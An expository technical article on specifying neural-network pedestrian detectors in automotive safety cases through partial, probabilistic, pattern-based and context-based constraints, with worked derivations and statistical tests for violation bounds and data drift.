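# Probabilistic, pattern-based and context-based constraints on neural networks in safety-critical systems

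## What a constraint on a neural network is, and why it is only partial

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Engineers fix its structure, feed it labelled data, and let an algorithm adjust a very large set of numbers until the outputs match the labels closely enough. Car makers use such networks to recognise lanes, vehicles and people. A mistake can kill someone, so the developers have to compile a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For conventional software, this argument relies on a specification that defines the correct output for every possible input. Nobody has managed to write such a specification for recognising people in camera images.

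Engineers do know some things about people in images, though. Very few people are taller than eight feet, bodies have a typical outline, and pedestrians tend to be near roads. A constraint is such knowledge stated formally as a condition on a network's inputs, its outputs, or the relation between them. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) proposes that developers collect these conditions in place of the specification they lack. The paper adapts ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, to machine learning (ML) components. Probabilistic, pattern-based and context-based constraints come from its list.

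### Why nobody can specify "pedestrian"

Suppose a car has a forward camera, a network that reports whether a pedestrian is in view, and a brake that acts on the report. The network is a function F from possible images (arrays of pixels) to the answers "yes" and "no". A complete specification would have to give the right answer for every such array.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, suggest that functions of this kind may be "inherently unspecifiable". They reason that "pedestrian" is a human category, and that psychological research suggests rules capture such categories only in part and people also need examples. For instance, the driving data set *Mixed Signals* (2025) defines its pedestrian label as individuals travelling on foot, including people walking or running. This definition does not settle whether the label covers a man sitting on the kerb or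 a child being carried by her father. Labellers have to settle these cases by convention, and different teams may settle them differently.

Salay and Czarnecki contrast "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" with "detect obstacles within 10 meters", and hold that engineers can specify the second precisely and program it with suitable sensors and signal processing. They would require developers to check at the start of development whether ordinary programming can acceptably meet the safety requirement, and to use it if it can. Since every pedestrian is an obstacle, the stricter obstacle rule might be enough for a car that only has to avoid pedestrians. It would not be enough if the car had to choose which of two obstacles to hit.

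This is probably too optimistic for an emergency brake, which must also avoid braking unnecessarily, because the car behind may not stop in time. *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, 2012) describes a radar-based emergency brake that may mistake a coke can or a gully cover for a car. According to the paper, a better sensor would help with the can, but the general problem would remain, because developers build dummy cars that look like real ones to the sensor and do no damage in a collision. A requirement to detect "obstacles worth braking for" would again include a part that cannot be specified.

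### Why a training set does not fill the gap

Spanfelner and colleagues, engineers at TÜV SÜD and Bosch, argue in the same paper that using labelled images as the specification leaves a gap in the safety process. Under ISO 26262, developers refine a safety goal into system requirements, then software requirements and finally code, checking each level against the one above. When only examples connect the goal to the software, tests can show that the general-purpose learning machinery works, meaning that each neuron computes what a neuron should, but not that the trained network meets the safety goal. The network is "correct by construction" for the examples, but the developers have no criterion for checking it on other images. The paper illustrates the danger with sample points that a straight line fits well enough, although a sine curve generated them.

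Salay and Czarnecki contrast a specification, which covers a potentially infinite set of inputs, with a training set, which is finite and can't be guaranteed to be representative. The learning algorithm may pick up incidental details of the collection, such as how the camera was mounted on the recording vehicle. Conditions may also change after release, so that the data no longer represent them. The cases that matter most for safety are often rare. The *data card nuScenes*, a summary of a public collection of driving scenes, lists 208,240 three-dimensional boxes around adult pedestrians and 2,066 around children. On data with those proportions, a detector that found every adult and missed every child would still find 99 percent of the two groups combined. The counts do not prove that any real detector does this, but an overall error rate would barely reveal it if one did.

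Labels can also be inconsistent. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) reports an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81 percent of the time on average. Pedestrians are a less vague category than web pages, so the figure does not carry over to them, but labels for any concept without a fixed definition vary in the same way.

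### What a missing specification costs

ISO 26262 sorts safety requirements into four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. For each level, it rates software development methods as highly recommended, recommended, or neither. Salay and Czarnecki used these ratings to calculate what share of the standard's verification methods, and what share of its testing methods, stays usable when developers lack either a specification or an implementation that a person can read and interpret. "Verification" here has the standard's broad sense, which includes inspections and walk-throughs as well as formal proof.

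For a level a, the score is

S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

where both sums run over all methods m of the given type. C(m) is 1 if the method remains applicable and 0 if it does not. R(m, a) is the weight, 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. The published figure is the average of S(a) over the four levels.

The standard's error-handling methods were not part of this scoring, but their ratings show how the weights work. At ASIL D, two of the four methods are highly recommended and two are recommended, for a total weight of 6. If some condition ruled out independent parallel redundancy, one of the highly recommended methods, the score would fall to 4/6, or 0.67. At ASIL A, the standard has no recommendation for or against redundancy, so ruling it out would leave the score at 1.

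| What the developers have | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, interpretable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification, implementation not interpretable | 0.26 | 0.97 |

The pattern is much the same at all four levels of risk, with standard deviations across the levels of 0.03 or less. Without a specification, developers lose about half of both the verification and testing methods. An unreadable implementation rules out three quarters of the weighted verification methods but very few testing methods, because a tester needs to know the right answer but doesn't need to look inside the implementation.

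Neither row describes the pedestrian detector, which has no complete specification and, if it is a deep network, no readable implementation. The paper gives no score for that combination. Its figures imply that at most 0.26 of verification and 0.52 of testing would remain, because lacking both a specification and a readable implementation cannot leave more methods usable than lacking only one.

The scores measure applicability, weighted by how strongly the first edition of the standard (2011) recommended each method. They do not measure how many faults a method finds, so a usable method counts in full even if it catches almost nothing. Each C(m) is also a yes-or-no judgement by the researchers. A rougher count in the 2017 paper supports the same conclusion. Salay and colleagues found that about 40 percent of the 34 techniques the standard lists for individual software units do not apply to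 ML components at all, often because they presuppose program code, as does the rule against using one variable name for several purposes.

### Partial specifications

If the whole specification is out of reach, developers can still write down the part they know. Salay and colleagues recommended this in 2017 in a couple of sentences, and the 2018 report turned the suggestion into definitions. A partial specification is a set of constraints that every input-output pair of the function must satisfy. Each constraint can take the form of a precondition, which an input may or may not meet, and a postcondition, which must hold of the input and its output together whenever the precondition holds:

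for every input I: if I ⊨ pre, then (I, F(I)) ⊨ post

The symbol ⊨ is read as "meets". The specification must allow at least one output for every legal input, or no function could meet it. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each input, but a partial one may allow several, and training determines which of these the network produces.

Suppose, for example, that the detector also reports a distance, and that its developers require this distance to be between 0 and 80 metres if the image's average brightness is above 20 on a scale from 0 to 255. Dark images fail the precondition, so the constraint requires nothing of the output for them. For a bright image with a pedestrian 5 metres away, a report of 70 metres satisfies the constraint. The constraint rules out absurd distances, such as negative ones, for every bright image, including images that nobody has ever taken, but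 it does not rule out a wrong distance that is plausible.

Salay and Czarnecki therefore ask for the strongest partial specification that developers can find, the one that leaves the least to learning. They pair it with a separate specification of the training and test data, which must cover whatever the constraints do not. Developers can use the constraints when assembling data, choosing the type of model, training the network, and proving properties of the trained network. During operation, a separate program can compare the network's outputs with the constraints.

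### Necessary and sufficient conditions

For a function that answers yes or no, constraints often come as necessary or sufficient conditions. A necessary condition holds for every member of a class, so an object that fails it is out. A sufficient condition holds only for members, so an object that meets it is in. In symbols, with C for the condition:

necessary: F(I) = yes ⇒ I ⊨ C

sufficient: I ⊨ C ⇒ F(I) = yes

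Salay and Czarnecki give one necessary and one sufficient condition for being a pedestrian. The necessary condition is being less than 8 feet (about 2.4 metres) tall. This rules out anything taller, but a shorter object could still be something else, such as a dustbin. The sufficient condition is having two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing. Anything that fits this description counts as a pedestrian, but many pedestrians do not fit it, such as a wheelchair user or a person whose head is hidden behind a parked van. This condition is also hard to check on an actual image because "leg" is no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian", a difficulty known as the grounding problem.

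The body description identifies clear members of the class, the height limit excludes clear non-members, and the network has to classify the cases in between. If developers could refine the two conditions until no cases remained between them, the specification would be complete and the network would be unnecessary.

Neither example is strictly true. A mannequin has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head but is not a person. A street performer on stilts may fit the same body description and stand ten feet tall, so the sufficient condition requires "yes" and the necessary condition requires "no". No output can satisfy both, so under the formal definition the pair is not a valid specification for that image. This looseness seems to be recognised, since both examples are qualified in passing with the phrase "with high likelihood", but the formal definition covers all pairs. The height limit is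 plainly an illustration, since it was 9 feet in the 2017 paper. Constraints like these are defeasible, meaning that they usually hold but can be wrong in a given case. For a brake, the direction of the error matters, because a false sufficient condition makes the car stop for a mannequin, while a false necessary condition makes it ignore the performer if the system uses that condition to discard detections.

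### Invariance and equivariance

Another kind of constraint compares the network's outputs on two related inputs. An invariant is a change g to the input that must leave the output as it was:

F(g(I)) = F(I)

The standard example is moving the content of an image one pixel to the right. If there was a pedestrian before, there is one after. Salay and Czarnecki also mention changes of lighting or season, and the presence of snow. Equivariance is the more general notion. A change g to the input must produce a corresponding change g' in the output:

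F(g(I)) = g'(F(I))

For example, a function that reduces the resolution of an image must turn its output by 90 degrees when the input turns by 90 degrees. Similarly, when a pedestrian shifts within an image, the box that a detector draws around that person should shift too.

Developers can test an invariant without knowing the right answer, by shifting an unlabelled image and checking whether the two outputs agree. Agreement proves little by itself, because a detector that always answers "no" satisfies every invariant. The one-pixel-shift invariant also needs a precondition, such as that the whole person stays in view. If it applied to every image, a detector that answers "yes" for a pedestrian would have to keep answering "yes" after repeated shifts had moved the pedestrian out of the frame and left only an empty street.

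These rules can add something that the other constraints leave out, but only if the specification is partial, because a complete specification would already imply them.

### The three families

The constraints described so far are logical conditions that an input-output pair, or two pairs in the case of invariants, either meets or breaks. Salay and Czarnecki noticed that much of what people know about pedestrians does not take this form. They set a looser standard for specifications, requiring that each describe a large set of instances, have a formally defined meaning, and let a person understand the limits of the set and a machine draw inferences from it. They then listed three other types of specification, with a sentence or two on each.

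Probabilistic constraints apply to a collection of cases. In the paper's example, the heights of pedestrians may fit a known probability distribution. No single detection can violate this constraint, since a very short pedestrian is merely unusual, but a training set or a month of detections from the road can violate it if too many of the heights fall where the distribution has few people. Such a constraint can reveal that something is wrong with a collection without identifying any particular error in it.

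Pattern-based constraints use shapes instead of logical sentences, such as an outline that every image of a pedestrian must be able to fit into. The constraint still tests a single image, and in logical terms the outline is a necessary condition. Developers draw or model the shape directly, so they do not have to define "torso" in words. The pattern language must have a formal definition, because otherwise two engineers could disagree about whether a given figure fits.

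Context-based constraints need information beyond the image and the network's answer. In the paper's example, a pedestrian must be within X metres of the road and cannot be in a shop window, because a figure there may be a mannequin. A checking program cannot work out from the answer "yes" where the road is or what a shop window looks like, so somebody first has to place the image and the answer in a wider description of the scene. That description comes from maps, other sensors or other networks, each with its own errors. The paper gives no value for X, and its shop-window rule excludes real people, such as an employee dressing the window, as well as mannequins.

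The two Waterloo researchers returned to partial specifications in a 2019 conference paper. According to Shahbeigi and Hawkins, it covers how to use them at various stages of development and sets out requirements for a specification language, including that it accommodate uncertainty and suit the kind of input. In their own 2025 survey, Shahbeigi and Hawkins still treat "pedestrian" as inherently unspecifiable and partial specification as the viable way forward, but they do not settle how much of a partial specification is enough.

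## Deriving constraints from hazards and choosing their form

The developers of the emergency brake could list thousands of facts about pedestrians, but most would have no bearing on whether the car hits one. To find the relevant ones, they can start from the accident and work backwards to the network. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) summarises the steps car makers already follow: define the system, analyse its hazards, set a safety goal for each hazardous event, and derive requirements that meet the goals. With a learned detector, developers also have to collect what they know about pedestrians and turn each item into a constraint.

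### From the hazard to a safety condition

A hazard is a state or event of the system that could lead to a crash. To find hazards, engineers ask how each function could deviate from its intended operation. An emergency brake could act too late or not at all, and the car would hit a pedestrian. It could also act when nobody is in the way, and the car behind might run into the braking car. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises, and how well the people involved could still avoid harm. These ratings determine the ASIL.

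The goal "do not hit pedestrians" must then become a condition on states, such as the car's speed and its distance from a person ahead. The set of safe states S should contain only states from which the car can still stop in time. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h with a pedestrian five metres ahead is not in a safe state, even though it has not hit anyone yet, because no controller can prevent the collision. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, call a set like S a safety envelope. They count the brake as safe if it takes every state in S to another state in S. The envelope leaves out any state that nobody has shown to be safe, even if it is safe. They admit that engineers know very little about constructing envelopes systematically.

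### Whether to use machine learning at all

Once the safety condition is clear, developers can ask whether they need a neural network. Salay and Czarnecki's rule is to program whatever can acceptably be programmed, and they turn this rule into a formal decision gate. If programming can meet only some of a component's requirements, the developers should consider splitting the component into a programmed part and a learned part.

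They can also replace a requirement that nobody can program, such as "detect pedestrians", with a stronger one that someone can, such as "detect obstacles". The stronger rule makes the car brake unnecessarily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 10,000 km of city driving a car meets one pedestrian it must brake for and 40 plastic bags, clouds of steam and drain covers that its sensors report as obstacles. The rule would cause 40 needless emergency stops and one useful one. This is probably unacceptable at 50 km/h, but the rule might suit a delivery vehicle travelling at 10 km/h, because it can stop within about 2 metres and a needless stop does little harm.

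Most perception functions will still need a network because they lack a specification, as *Certified Control* (2021) also argues. However, Rueß and Burton mention that engineers can later abandon a learned prototype and return to conventional control if arguing for the prototype's safety proves too costly and the conventional system performs well enough.

### What the network must deliver

Only outputs that can lead to a hazard need safety constraints. In Salay and Czarnecki's example, a detector draws boxes around objects and names them, but only the boxes affect safety, so the naming function needs less rigorous development. For the pedestrian brake, both the detection of a pedestrian and the distance affect safety.

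Rueß and Burton derive the condition on such outputs with a notion from program verification. The weakest precondition of a program, for a desired result, is the set of all inputs from which the program is certain to reach that result. They apply it to the controller, the part of the system that turns the network's output into braking. The desired result is that the system stays in S:

for every state x in S: perception(x) ∈ wp(controller)(S)

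Here perception(x) is the network's output in state x, and wp(controller)(S) is the set of outputs from which the controller keeps the system in S. If the network meets the condition, the next state is also in S and the same argument applies again. The condition allows any network error that does not make the controller take the system out of S.

Read literally, the formula has one set of acceptable outputs for all states. But an output of "22 metres" may be harmless when the pedestrian is 20 metres away and fatal when she is 10 metres away. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) therefore uses a separate set M(x, e) for each true state x and environment e. It constructs these sets so that the whole system stays safe whichever member of M(x, e) the network returns.

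The following example shows the derivation with invented numbers. A car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, towards a person standing in the road. Half a second passes between the camera image and the start of braking, and the car then slows at 8 m/s². It needs

v·t + v²/(2a) = 13.9 · 0.5 + 13.9²/(2 · 8) ≈ 6.9 + 12.1 = 19.0 metres

to stop. The controller starts braking when the reported distance is 22 metres or less, and keeps braking until the car stands still. When the pedestrian is 19 metres away, the report must therefore be no higher than 22 metres. This gives the constraint that the detector may overstate the distance by at most 3 metres. If the detector misses the pedestrian entirely, it also breaks the constraint, since having no report is as bad as having an infinitely large one.

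This constraint is stricter than the weakest precondition. Reporting a pedestrian as 60 metres away when they are 40 metres away violates the constraint but does no harm, because the controller would not brake at either distance. Developers may still prefer the stricter rule because it is easier to state and test.

The allowance of 3 metres also depends on several assumptions. If the camera takes ten images a second, the car moves 1.4 metres between images, and the last image taken in time to stop may show the pedestrian 20.4 metres away. The allowance then shrinks to 1.6 metres, unless the half second already includes the wait for an image. At 60 km/h the car needs 25.7 metres to stop, and on a wet road that limits braking to 5 m/s² it needs 26.2 metres even at 50 km/h. Braking at 22 metres would be too late in both cases, however good the detector is. The constraint therefore needs a precondition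 that limits speed and road surface, and beyond those limits the developers have to change the controller.

Avoiding needless braking limits the error in the other direction. If the developers tolerate braking for a pedestrian up to 30 metres away, the detector may understate the distance by at most 8 metres. The permitted error then ranges from 8 metres too short to 3 metres too long, and a requirement on the average error would not reflect this difference.

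### Why real systems resist the derivation

The example has one speed, one motionless person and a controller with a single rule. Real braking involves several moving people, uncertain friction and a controller that also uses earlier images. Rueß and Burton suggest writing out the successive exchanges between perception and control when there are only a few of them. They also note that S describes the environment, while the network's output belongs to the system's internal model of it. Someone has to relate the two, and the calculation is feasible only with simplified descriptions of both. The paper presents the approach as an initial idea that still needs testing on demanding real systems.

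Later and related work mostly avoids computing the exact set. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) assumes a perfect observer and a controller that together keep the system within a safe set, because learned perception depends on the environment in complex ways and some existing techniques for proving safety do not apply directly. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) reports that the perception software in its landing and drone-racing studies is well beyond what network verification tools can handle. The paper instead searches for a set of environments in which the system meets its requirement, or for one environment in which it fails.

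In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022), a network estimates the position of a pendulum from camera images, and a controller has to keep it within 45 degrees of upright. The controller succeeds if perception is perfect, but noise and the network's limited size make errors inevitable. The researchers therefore try to limit high-risk errors without demanding equal accuracy everywhere.

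Any derived constraint is also tied to one controller. If the developers replace it, the old guarantee is still enough provided that the new controller accepts every output that the old one accepted:

wp(old controller)(S) ⊆ wp(new controller)(S)

Rueß and Burton print this inclusion in reverse, apparently by mistake. If the developers lower the braking threshold from 22 metres to 20, the allowance falls from 3 metres to 1, and a detector that met the old constraint may fail the new one.

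### Collecting knowledge and choosing a family

The 3-metre constraint compares the reported distance with the true distance, which engineers can measure on a test track but which is not available to a car in traffic. Knowledge about pedestrians allows checks that don't need a correct answer. For each piece of knowledge, developers can ask which dangerous error it would reveal.

Height, for example, can reveal errors in distance. Suppose the system calculates a person's height from the size of the box in the image and the reported distance. If it reports a person 1.70 metres tall at 23 metres when she is really at 19, her calculated height is 2.06 metres. The 4-metre error breaks the 3-metre constraint, but her calculated height is within the 8-foot (2.44-metre) limit, which it would exceed only at a reported distance of more than 27 metres. A probabilistic constraint could detect the error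 if it is systematic. If the detector reports 22 metres for everyone at 19, the calculated heights of people who average 1.70 metres will average 1.97 metres, and a large collection of detections would show this clearly.

The same knowledge can take more than one form. A limit without exceptions fits an ordinary precondition and postcondition, while knowledge of how often something happens needs a probabilistic constraint. Pattern-based constraints suit shapes that engineers can draw but cannot define in words. Knowledge about the surroundings or earlier images needs a context-based constraint.

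| What developers know | Form of constraint | What it can judge | Extra data needed | Hard or defeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car needs 19 m to stop | Precondition and postcondition | One output | True distance from a reference measurement | Hard, within the stated speed and road surface |
| How heights are distributed | Probabilistic | Only many outputs | Body measurements for the local population | Defeasible, since a school outing can shift the heights |
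| The outline of a body | Pattern-based | One output | A set of outlines or a body model | Defeasible, because of wheelchairs and hidden limbs |
| Pedestrians tend to be near roads | Context-based | One output | A map or a separate road detector | Defeasible |
| Nobody runs faster than 15 m/s | Context-based | One output and the one before it | Times of the images and the car's own movement | Hard for people, defeasible for measured positions |

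The last row shows that a constraint can be hard as a statement about the world but defeasible as a check. No pedestrian moves more than 1.5 metres in a tenth of a second, but a reported position can jump further because of measurement error or because the system has confused two people.

### Hard and defeasible constraints

When an output breaks a hard constraint, there must be an error in the network or in the data used for the check. Breaking a defeasible constraint only makes an error more likely. How much more likely depends on how often real pedestrians and false detections each break the constraint.

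In a hypothetical example, a detector reports 1,000 pedestrians, of which 900 are real, and a rule requires each of them to be near the road. Two percent of the real pedestrians and 40 percent of the false detections break the rule, so it flags 18 real people and 40 false detections. A flagged detection is therefore false with a probability of 40/58, or 69 percent, which would be a good reason to check it again. But if the system discarded every detection that broke the rule, it would not brake for 18 real people.

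Developers can sometimes turn a defeasible constraint into a hard one by loosening it. A height limit of 12 feet would allow for the street performer on stilts, but it would exclude fewer false detections than a lower limit. Developers can also add a precondition that removes the exceptions. For example, they could apply the shop-window rule only on roads without shops, but it would be of little use there. They can also state how often exceptions may occur, which makes the constraint probabilistic. Rueß and Burton note that weakest preconditions also have a probabilistic version, in which a state belongs to a set only with a certain probability.

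### Language models as drafters of constraints

Writing constraints requires knowledge of both the application and a formal language, so researchers have tried to pass some of the work to large language models (LLMs). Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose that models draft contracts for perception components. Each contract would list assumptions, such as sensor quality and the operating domain, and expected properties of the output, such as consistency over time. Engineers would have to check that each draft has correct syntax and types, can be satisfied, traces to a system requirement, and agrees with observed behaviour. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) proposes instructing the model to attach a confidence level and evidence to every hazard or constraint, and never to present its analysis as ready for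 certification. Both are proposed procedures and don't show how accurate the drafts would be.

The experiments so far concern hazard ratings, conventional software and test scenarios, so they are only indirect evidence about constraints on a detector. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, tested nine models on hazard analyses from industrial projects, all about a car that produces drive force unintentionally. The models identified the people at risk almost perfectly, but their best score for the ASIL was only 0.261 on a scale where 1 is perfect (macro-F1, which gives rare and common levels equal weight). In one case, a person was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing from 40 km/h. The experts judged that the driver could easily avoid a collision and assigned ASIL B, while the model judged the situation hard to control and assigned D. Rating a hazard too low is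 more dangerous. The models wrongly placed 14.9 percent of the cases that experts rated A to C below every ASIL, and this share rose to 41.0 percent when the researchers asked them to write out their reasoning first.

Translating a requirement that engineers have already written works better, at least with enough support. *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) translates 79 real requirements for spacecraft control software into linear temporal logic (LTL), which expresses conditions over time with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". The system looks up technical terms in a data dictionary, has the model rewrite the requirement in a fixed template, and converts the template to LTL with ordinary rules. It achieved 85 percent precision and 88 percent recall. However, the paper formalises one 44.8-second condition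 as "greater than" in one place and "at most" in another, and a similar reversal in the 3-metre constraint would permit the errors it should forbid.

Automatic checks do not catch every such mistake. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a system translated requirements from aerospace, robotics, autonomous driving and other fields into logical formulas. A verifier confirmed that 86 percent of the formulas were satisfiable, meaning that some behaviour could meet each one, but only 28 percent were equivalent to the reference formula. At least 58 percent were therefore satisfiable but not equivalent to the reference. Part of the difficulty is that, as *VeriTrans* (2026) points out, several logically distinct formulas may plausibly match one description. For example, "accurate to 3 metres" could limit overstatement, error in both directions, or average error, and a detector could satisfy any of these. The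 constraints must also be compatible with one another, and *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes checking a whole set of such requirements efficiently as an open problem.

Checks built for a narrow purpose can help catch faulty specifications. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model draft specifications of dangerous traffic situations and used a type checker to return faulty drafts for repair. The method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of 16 types of pre-crash situation. However, these specifications constrain the test scenarios, not the network under test.

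A draft may also copy the faults of the system it should constrain. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models a written requirement and a C program that did not meet it, without telling them that the program was wrong. With its reasoning mode switched off, each model wrote a correct specification for only about a quarter of the 903 faulty programs. Across the three models, 185 faulty programs passed verification against the drafted specification. In 111 of these cases the specification reproduced the program's error, and in the other 74 it was too weak to expose the error. A model that drafts constraints from a detector's past outputs could likewise treat the detector's usual errors as normal. Developers can test for this with cases whose answer they already know. For example, a draft of the 3-metre constraint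 must reject a report of 23 metres for a pedestrian at 19 metres.

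## Writing and testing probabilistic constraints

Probabilistic constraints apply to many cases at once. Developers can base one on the distribution of people's heights in the city where the car will drive, or on how often they will allow the detector to overestimate a pedestrian's distance by more than 3 metres. These two constraints need different data and different tests.

### Population constraints and violation bounds

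A population constraint compares the distribution of some quantity in a batch of outputs with a distribution that the developers know from elsewhere:

d(P_W, P_0) ≤ τ

For heights, P_W is the distribution reported during time window W, and P_0 is the reference distribution. The function d measures how far apart the two are, for example by the difference between their means, and τ is the largest difference the developers will tolerate.

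A violation bound limits how often an ordinary constraint C may fail:

Pr[(I, F(I)) ⊭ C] ≤ ε, for a random input I from the distribution D

Developers only ever see a sample, so they also have to state how confident they want to be. With invented values, a full statement might look like this:

| What to state | Population constraint on heights | Violation bound on distance errors |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Heights of people who walk in the operating domain | Encounters with pedestrians, in the proportions in which the car meets them |
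| Time window | One week of driving | The life of this version of the network, while traffic still resembles D |
| Tolerance | The mean may differ by 10 cm | At most 1 encounter in 10,000 with an overstatement above 3 m |
| Confidence | 95 percent | 95 percent |

No single output can violate a population constraint. If heights are normally distributed with a mean of 1.70 metres and a standard deviation of 0.10 metres, about 62 people in 10,000 are 1.45 metres tall or shorter, so an output of 1.45 metres may well be correct. With a violation bound, engineers can identify each output that violates C, but one violation does not refute the bound unless ε is zero.

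### Testing the heights

Suppose the detector reports 400 heights with a mean of 1.67 metres. The usual test divides the difference from the expected mean by the standard error, which is the typical random variation of a mean over n cases:

z = (1.67 − 1.70) / (0.10/√400) = −0.03/0.005 = −6

If the heights came from the reference distribution, z would lie beyond ±1.96 about 5 percent of the time and beyond ±6 about twice in a billion times.

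However, the calculation treats the 400 heights as independent. A camera takes many images of the same person, and if each person supplies ten frames with identical heights, the sample contains only 40 people. The standard error rises to 1.6 cm and z shrinks to about −1.9, which is not enough to reject the reference distribution at the 5 percent level. With m frames per person and a correlation ρ between them, the effective sample size is

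n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

For a correlation of 0.5, this gives 73 people and a z of −2.6. Developers can avoid the problem by counting one height per person, if the system can recognise when successive boxes show the same person.

Even a z of −6 would not show that the detector is dangerous. Calculated heights scale with the reported distance, so a mean that is 1.8 percent too low suggests that the distances are also 1.8 percent too short, or 0.3 metres at 19 metres, and the car would brake slightly early. Any difference becomes statistically significant in a large enough sample. With 40,000 independent people, for example, a mean of 1.698 metres gives a z of −4.

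The developers should therefore base the tolerance on the hazard. A mean height of 1.80 metres would correspond to distances overstated by 5.9 percent, or 1.1 metres at 19 metres, which is about a third of the 3-metre allowance. If the developers accept means between 1.60 and 1.80 metres, they can check whether the whole 95 percent confidence interval lies in that range. For 40 people with a mean of 1.67 metres, the interval runs from 1.64 to 1.70 metres, so the constraint holds.

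The mean does not describe the shape of the distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares cumulative curves, which give the share of people below each height, and measures the largest vertical gap between them. Lowering every height by 3 cm opens a gap of about 0.12. The 5 percent threshold is 0.068 with 400 independent people and roughly 0.21 with 40, so this test would also probably detect the difference only in the larger sample. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes the Anderson–Darling test, an alternative that gives more weight to the tails. It may suit pedestrians better, because children and gross distance errors both appear in the tails.

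### Bounding the rate of violations

Now suppose the developers test the 3-metre constraint in n independent encounters from D and find no violation. If the true probability of a violation is p, a clean run has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent bound is the value of p at which a clean run would still happen 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small

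Showing with 95 percent confidence that the violation rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a violation, which is 3 divided by the bound. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so the developers need about 46,000 trials. If they planned to allow one violation and found one, they would need about 47,000 trials for 95 percent confidence.

A 95 percent confidence level means that a network whose violation rate is above the bound passes the test at most 5 percent of the time. If developers test 20 networks with violation rates right at the bound, on average one will pass by luck. Test results from before retraining also don't count toward the retrained network. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, point to a similar condition in IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO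 26262 derives. Its guidance on estimating failure probabilities from past operation applies only if the software is exactly the same.

The developers also have to choose what counts as a trial. At ten images a second, a detector processes 30,000 images in 50 minutes, but these may show only a few hundred people. A limit of 1 violation in 10,000 images would also allow one violation every 17 minutes of driving on average. For an emergency brake, it makes more sense to count each encounter with a person as one trial, but the developers then need 30,000 different encounters, each with a reference measurement of the distance.

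Kaindl and Kramer want to pass such bounds on to the hazard analysis, where the probability of a hazard must stay below a tolerable rate. This would go further than ISO 26262, which requires no explicit probabilities for software. Their vision paper relies on generalisation bounds, which take the error on the training set and add a term for the complexity of the model:

true error ≤ training error + f(model class, training set, δ), with probability at least 1 − δ

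The available bounds for deep networks were still orders of magnitude away from the measured errors. The 3/n bound avoids the complexity term by using fresh test cases. For some networks and distributions, software can compute the violation probability exactly. All of these approaches depend on D matching the conditions on the road.

### Testing for drift

Developers can use a two-sample test, which needs no written reference distribution, to check whether conditions have changed. It compares a sample from development with one from operation, under the null hypothesis that both come from the same distribution. The KS test also works here for heights, but images contain far too many pixel values for it, so developers first reduce each image to a short list of features. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that the result can depend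 on this representation. For example, a test on the features cannot detect fog if fog does not change them.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a common test for such features. It maps both samples into a mathematical space in which differences in shape also appear as differences between means, and measures the distance between the two means. Another method is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If it does no better than a coin toss on cases it has not seen, it has found no difference. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, relate the classifier's true accuracy to the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions P and Q assign to any event:

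2 · (accuracy − 0.5) ≤ TV(P, Q)

Lu and colleagues developed their test to compare road trials, where one version of the driving software can seem safer only because it was driven in easier traffic. They checked the test on synthetic data with known differences. The classifier's accuracy was 49.9 percent when there was no difference, 53.1 percent for a small local difference and 64.9 percent for a large one. The p-value was 0.012 for both the small and the large difference, so it indicated that the samples differed but not by how much. The accuracy also indicated the size of the difference, which developers need to set a tolerance.

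Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, applied a drift test to an object detector's camera images, taken from the BDD100K collection of 100,000 driving images. Xu built training sets of 40,000 images, ranging from daytime only to half night-time, reduced the images to a few features, and calculated the MMD between the training images and a night-time validation set. Xu then used a generative network to turn day images into artificial night images, and trained and tested the detector again. Xu expected the MMD to shrink and reports that the retrained detector outperformed the original. A smaller MMD alone would not have shown that the detector had improved, because the selected features can become more alike even if the generator distorts the pedestrians. Xu warns that such generators can introduce errors of this kind.

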